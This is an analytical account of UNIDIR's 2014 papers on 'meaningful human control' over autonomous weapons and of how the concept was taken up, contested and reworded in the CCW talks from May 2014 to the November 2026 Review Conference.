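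Article 36 also objected to the ministry's description of proportionality as a problem that is "difficult for a machine to solve". In the group's view, no formula determines when civilian harm outweighs military advantage. It also held that the law gets its authority from people who make that moral judgement and could choose to break the rules. On this view, the answer to UNIDIR's closing question would be no, however capable the machine.

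### What UNIDIR took from it

UNIDIR credited Article 36 and put three questions to states:

1. What is the nature of the human control that people should exercise over increasingly autonomous systems?
2. Are limits programmed in advance, such as the area, the duration and what to do in an ambiguous situation, an adequate form of human control or a replacement for control in real time?
3. What constitutes meaningful human control over specific individual attacks?

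The second question is the hardest, as a weapon described earlier by Article 36 shows. A commander fires a sensor-fused munition over a chosen area, and it strikes the first object whose heat signature matches its programming. People have chosen the area, the time and the target profile, but a tractor or a school bus might also fit that profile, and the commander cannot intervene after launch. This counts as control, if at all, only because the area is small and the time is short.

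UNIDIR suggested focusing on control of "attacks", since humanitarian law already defines the term. A stronger reason for this focus is that control over each attack would keep the people who "plan or decide upon" it able to carry out their duties under Additional Protocol I. As the NGO Article 36 explained in an April 2016 background paper, they must verify the target, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances require.

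The legal definition of an attack doesn't establish where one attack ends. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may involve several strikes on several objects, and feared that autonomy would broaden the concept further. For instance, a state could describe a week-long hunt for tanks across a region as one attack and claim that one human decision at the start was enough. UNIDIR's proposal therefore depends on states also limiting how large and how long an attack can be.

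UNIDIR endorsed the concept cautiously, writing that it "may be a useful approach to engaging in discussions" aimed at analysing or regulating these weapons. Article 36 wanted a treaty that required it, but UNIDIR did not define the concept, propose it as a legal rule or judge whether any weapon met it. UNIDIR was firmer in saying that the concept focuses on people's responsibilities instead of on changing technology, and that it is accessible to people with little technical expertise. It said only that the concept "might" give states common ground for evaluating particular weapons.

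### The second paper

Later in 2014 UNIDIR devoted its second paper to meaningful human control. People had already begun to change what that control was supposed to cover. Human Rights Watch (2013), for example, had called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". UNIDIR left a blank after "Meaningful Human Control over" in one heading and offered three ways to fill it: weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks.

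Whether humans have control depends on what they are supposed to control. The crew of a ship with an automatic defence gun control the weapon system, because they can switch it off. They do not directly control its critical functions, because the gun tracks, selects and fires on targets without further human input. Whether they control each attack depends on whether switching the gun on counts as deciding to make that attack.

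UNIDIR then listed eight parameters that shape control. Six concern the weapon and its use: how well people understand its function, where it may operate, for how long, how predictable it is, whether it targets objects or people, and whether it stays in place or moves in search of targets. UNIDIR corrected two weaknesses in the first paper's list by including the type of target and treating predictability as largely a product of other parameters. The remaining two parameters, standards of compliance and verification, are more about enforcing a rule once one exists than about control.

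UNIDIR raised doubts about most of these. Time limits have precedents, including a 1907 Hague convention on sea mines and the CCW's rules on remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. But a commander might reactivate the weapon whenever its time ran out, and it would be hard to verify that an underwater vehicle had stopped acting autonomously while it was out of contact. Compliance was just as difficult, because the law expects soldiers to obey it every time and may punish those who don't, while no machine works perfectly or can be punished.

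The paper also considered two rival ways to frame the debate. One would judge weapons only by how predictably they comply with humanitarian law. Engineers could, at least in theory, test this before deployment and compare the weapon with soldiers. But tests may not resemble the battlefield, and software would have to replace legal judgement with data. UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept an algorithm that classed all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. This approach also assumes that existing law has settled every ethical question.

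The other rival standard would require a person to intend each potentially lethal attack. It reflects the widespread feeling that machines should not kill people without anyone intending it, but it is hard to say whose intent should count. If a programmer's intent were enough, almost any autonomous weapon would meet the standard.

UNIDIR concluded that meaningful human control was broad enough to include both. That breadth helps to start a conversation, but it also lets a government that cares only about test results use the same words as a campaigner who wants a person to approve every attack. Article 36 seems to have noticed this risk. In its *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’* (2015), it told delegates that it did not regard the concept as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. UNIDIR called the concept an approach and "not a solution", and doubted that it needed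 a precise definition, since treaties use phrases such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

### The objections and Article 36's reply

Horowitz and Scharre were more concerned about vagueness. Without a clear definition, they wrote, the phrase "meaningful human control" at best "merely shifts the debate" to what "meaningful" means, and at worst leads to flawed policy. They did not want to abandon the phrase, however, and proposed a definition with three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control.

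Scharre had earlier criticized the minimum standard that ICRAC proposed at the May 2014 meeting, which required a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Taken strictly, he argued, this would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". A catapult's stone can't be recalled after launch. The argument is decisive against ICRAC's wording but much weaker against Article 36's, which asks for "adequate" information and which Horowitz and Scharre called more appropriate. It also doesn't show that every weapon in service is under adequate control. Article 36 wanted states to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had, which include the munition that might mistake a school bus for a tank.

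The United States objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, called it subjective and preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the Pentagon's 2012 directive. He argued that the relationship between people and machines extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the moment it engages a target. American delegates also argued that no single standard would fit every weapon. Reaching Critical Will, in its *CCW Report* of that year, found it unclear where they would draw the line for an individual attack.

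In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States explained that the directive's wording reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" programmed to make decisions related to targeting. The Department of Defense kept that wording when it updated the directive in January 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another revision, and Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks if the new version curtailed commanders' ability to exercise human judgement.

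Article 36 responded to the charge that the concept was vague. In its briefing for the May 2014 meeting, it had already accepted "appropriate", "significant" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar ideas. Article 36 (2015) expressed surprise that some states called the concept vague while promising that their own weapons would always be under human control. In April 2016 it argued that any adjective leaves open which elements of human control are necessary, and that "meaningful" indicated that states still had to agree on them. The group proposed starting with predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with the possibility of intervening, and accountability.

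This answers the complaint that "meaningful" is imprecise, since "appropriate" is no more precise, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with the United States. The United States preferred "appropriate" because it wanted a standard that could vary with context, and Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly to avoid that variation. Article 36 wanted a person to make a legal judgement about every attack, while the American wording allows much of the human judgement to come earlier, when people design, test and authorize the weapon.

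## The paper's influence on the UN weapons talks

The paper's influence on the talks is difficult to trace because its two best-known phrases came from other organisations. UNIDIR credited "critical functions" to the ICRC and took "meaningful human control" from Article 36, so a diplomat who used either phrase may not have read the paper. The seven variables and the acceptability assessment would be better clues. A document that names the paper, or that records UNIDIR giving the same advice, is evidence that the paper was used. Other similarities don't establish influence, because people in Geneva in the spring of 2014 could have got these ideas from several sources.

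### UNIDIR's statement of 13 May 2014

Boulanin and Grip record that Kerstin Vignard urged the meeting on its first morning to concentrate on critical functions. This is the best evidence that the advice reached the talks, but it shows only that UNIDIR made its own argument to the governments it wanted to persuade, not that anyone used the paper, which probably came out after the meeting had closed.

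It is hard to tell how much notice delegates took. Thirty governments made opening statements that day, and most had presumably written them in advance. In *A cautiously optimistic first day*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Fihn (2014) listed UNIDIR among the speakers without describing what it had said, but quoted Article 36's demand for an explicit prohibition of weapons that operate "without meaningful human control over individual attacks".

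The meeting then began its detailed work with a session on technology, although UNIDIR thought states should not start there. At the end of the meeting, most delegations thought it was too early to agree on a definition. This matched UNIDIR's advice, but France and the United States had already held that view when they arrived.

One passage in the report by the meeting's chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, resembles the UNIDIR paper's seven variables. Boulanin and Grip quote him as writing that some experts had explained that a system's level of autonomy depends on how far people are engaged with it, and also on its environment, its function and the complexity of its tasks. Simon-Michel did not name the experts, but Paul Scharre is a likelier source than the paper. According to Wareham, Scharre told delegates on the first afternoon that people define autonomous weapons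 differently according to the level of human control, the weapon's complexity and the tasks it performs. That covers everything on the chair's list except the environment, which may have come from the roboticist Raja Chatila, who had just warned the same session about complex tasks in dynamic situations.

### How governments received meaningful human control

Simon-Michel circulated his draft report on the afternoon of 16 May, and delegations accepted it with minimal edits and no debate. He reported that many speakers thought meaningful human control could be useful in addressing autonomy, while others wanted to study the concept further. If UNIDIR's paper was published in the second half of May, the published version can hardly have shaped that passage. Vignard's speech might have influenced it, or an earlier draft of the paper might have, if UNIDIR had shown one to delegates privately.

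Campaigners described the reception more warmly. Acheson, in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, called the need for such control over targeting and attack decisions "the primary point of common ground" at the meeting. Wareham's report of September 2014 repeats that sentence almost word for word and draws on notes by Acheson's team at Reaching Critical Will, so the two accounts are not independent. Both also come from interested parties, since Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Reaching Critical Will belongs to one of the campaign's member organisations.

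Wareham named ten governments that had highlighted meaningful human control: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Her notes on the sessions show that their positions differed. Mexico asked for "a significant level of human control". France said that a fully autonomous lethal system would run counter to permanent human control. Germany asked what meaningful human control was, and suggested that it might guide states without being a legal principle. The United Kingdom explicitly committed itself to meaningful human control. Counting all of these as support is fair if one accepts Article 36's view that the adjective hardly matters, but it overstates agreement on the phrase.

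In a more cautious summary, Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, who chaired the technical session, reported a widespread understanding that people should always keep some sort of control, but no clear definition of what it should look like. Accounts from outside the campaign also confirm that there was interest. Boulanin and Grip name Austria, Germany and Sweden as governments that stressed meaningful human control over the decision to use lethal force. Heyns told the Arms Control Association a few days later that there had been "a lot of interest" in the idea that people must keep such control over each attack. An American official told the association that it was premature to consider where the discussions were leading.

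On the last day, Acheson wrote, only India and the United States seemed hesitant about meaningful human control. India called the concept vague. The American delegation argued that it left out much of what people do when they develop, acquire, deploy and use these weapons. Acheson also wrote that Pakistan, which wanted a ban, feared the concept would be a "weak" position if states adopted it as an alternative. Pakistan considered it useful only if it led to a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

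Two of the invited experts also had doubts about the concept. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia, said it could call many existing systems into question. Scharre thought it implied an idealised world. He said 23 countries were developing armed drones, and that programmers were already writing the code that would determine what an aircraft did when it lost contact with its operator.

Austria and Croatia took the strongest positions, neither of which UNIDIR had proposed. Austria said that weapons without meaningful human control contravene humanitarian law, and Croatia wanted states to recognise such control as a fundamental element of that law.

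### Other sources of the same ideas

The ICRC had a more direct route to governments than UNIDIR did. According to the summary of the ICRC's *Expert Meeting*, its March meeting brought together 13 individual experts and government experts from 21 states. UNIDIR's group that month had eleven members, and UNIDIR presented none of them as speaking for a government. The ICRC then presented its approach, based on critical functions, in a statement to the full CCW meeting on 13 May. Both organisations spoke that morning, so a delegate who took up the idea in the afternoon could have heard it from either.

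During the technical session, the ICRC also connected meaningful human control with autonomy in critical functions, two ideas that UNIDIR had set side by side. It noted how often speakers had mentioned meaningful human control, and suggested examining weapons already in service with such autonomy to see how armed forces understood and applied human control in practice. This proposal was more concrete than anything in UNIDIR's paper.

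Article 36 was also at the meeting, where Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, set out the areas the group considered key to the discussion. Some governments were already using the phrase "meaningful human control". Norway said in its opening statement that the tight limits on existing automatic weapons already ensured such control. This is close to an answer to UNIDIR's question about whether limits programmed in advance count as control, which UNIDIR very likely published after Norway's statement.

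Some of the same people also worked through more than one organisation. Heyns, a member of UNIDIR's expert group, addressed the CCW meeting in a personal capacity and called meaningful human control a "useful starting concept for the stage of debate we are at". This is nearly the same as UNIDIR's own judgement, and he might have taken it from the group's discussions or contributed it to them. Delegates who heard it from him had no reason to associate it with UNIDIR. Moyes belonged to both Article 36 and the expert group. UNIDIR helped to spread these ideas, but its influence can't be separated from that of these members.

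### November 2014 and UNIDIR's later work

The CCW's members met again in November to decide whether to continue the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* lists UNIDIR among the speakers who stressed the need for meaningful human control over attacks, along with Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, South Africa and three campaigning organisations. The list may overstate UNIDIR's commitment to the concept, since its second paper that year treated it as open to question. Reaching Critical Will put Germany and Sweden in a separate group that had asked for human control over decisions about life and death.

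The Netherlands, which had helped fund UNIDIR's project, wanted to explore the concept further in relation to the targeting process. UNIDIR may have influenced the Netherlands, or the Netherlands may have chosen the project because it was already interested. In its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), Article 36 asked states to bring concrete examples of how they controlled weapons that detect and engage targets. Russia doubted whether the talks should continue, but the members agreed to another informal meeting of up to five days in April 2015, under almost the same mandate as before.

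On 25 November 2014, the Washington-based Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Scharre worked, circulated a notice of UNIDIR's second paper. CNAS (2014) said that many countries and experts had already welcomed the objective of meaningful human control.

The 2014 paper's most visible legacy is the UNIDIR series that followed it. The second paper, on ethics and social values, developed the first paper's closing question of whether people would want a weapon to do what it could do. It argued that ethics was "close to the core" of the policy debate, because legal and technical discussions alone would not provide the prudence that good policy needs. The 2017 primer returned to definitions. The 2018 paper introduced artificial intelligence to readers without technical training, which is somewhat at odds with the 2014 paper's advice not to focus on the technology.

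A later UNIDIR project applied the functional approach more directly. It brought together 198 experts from 75 countries to discuss what would happen if armed forces introduced autonomy at various steps of the targeting cycle. The project let UNIDIR hear from a greater variety of countries, as it had wanted to in 2014. UNIDIR intended the resulting report to give negotiators a common base of knowledge.

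In 2021 UNIDIR also compared its research with the debates of the Group of Governmental Experts. The group had considered a "technology-neutral approach", which would define autonomy by the human element in a weapon's use and leave aside the weapon's technical features. UNIDIR compared this with its own finding that autonomy is not binary. It described autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and distinguished it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. The comparison shows that the institute and the group were working on the same problems, but not whether either influenced the other.

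### From expert meetings to a formal group

The Group of Governmental Experts replaced the informal meetings in December 2016. The mandate for the third and last informal meeting, reproduced by UNODA (the UN's disarmament office), had already allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drawn up. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. "Human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear. The emphasis on a weapon's whole life is closer to the American objection of May 2014 than to UNIDIR's suggestion that states concentrate on control of attacks. Another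 principle is that the technology should not be anthropomorphised. Scharre had given the same warning on the first day of the 2014 talks.

The group could not agree on a report in 2021, and its chair issued a summary instead (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*). In November 2023 the members gave the group the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument (United Nations, 2025). Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group during this period.

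Progress was slow, and the procedure was sometimes perfunctory. The members' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. But according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

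### The paper beside the later texts

The table compares the paper with texts and wording from the group's last few years, and lists others who had made a similar point by the end of the May 2014 meeting.

| Subject | UNIDIR in 2014 | The CCW later | Others by May 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Ask which functions are autonomous | Drafts of 2024 and 2025 describe weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening | The Pentagon; the ICRC |
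| Lethality | Doubted that "lethal" was helpful | The word was still in the group's name in September 2026 | The ICRC |
| Place and time | Asked whether programmed limits on area and duration are an adequate form of control | The group's 2023 report advises states, when necessary, to limit targets, duration, area and scale | Norway; Israel |
| Human control | Meaningful human control "may be a useful approach" | Delegates in 2026 discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Article 36; Heyns; several governments |

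The drafts follow the paper's general approach to functions, but they use the verbs of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, "select" and "engage". UNIDIR's view on lethality did not prevail, at least in the name of the weapons, which still includes the word "lethal".

The resemblance is closer on limits to place and time. The group's 2023 report also includes a limit on types of target, which UNIDIR added only in its second paper. But Israel had suggested one in May 2014, so its inclusion isn't evidence of UNIDIR's influence either. The limits also differ in purpose. UNIDIR wanted states to ask whether limits set in advance could replace real-time control, while the 2023 report recommends them as a means of complying with the law and doesn't answer that question.

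The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" looks like a compromise. It combines the "control" that Article 36 wanted with the "judgment" and sensitivity to context that the United States insisted on. At consultations in early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation treated the two terms as alternatives and wanted to prohibit any system that allowed neither. Some participants complained that the chair's draft had dropped agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Predictability was one of UNIDIR's seven variables. The Dutch delegation called it "key" in May 2014, and France asked the legal experts to define it.

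### The decision of November 2026

The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what came next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two proposals. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador about to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

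Neither proposal was adopted unchanged. According to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a legally binding treaty, but an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, the conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding.

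The Guardian described the outcome as a collapse. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, called it a minimal consensus among the treaty's 128 parties. It fell well short of what most governments had asked for, but it went slightly further than the 2023 mandate because states must now write an instrument rather than just its elements. Both mandates left the instrument's legal force open.

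Three days before the decision, the ICRC was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". UNIDIR had recommended the phrase "meaningful human control" for discussion in 2014, but had suggested applying it to "attacks".
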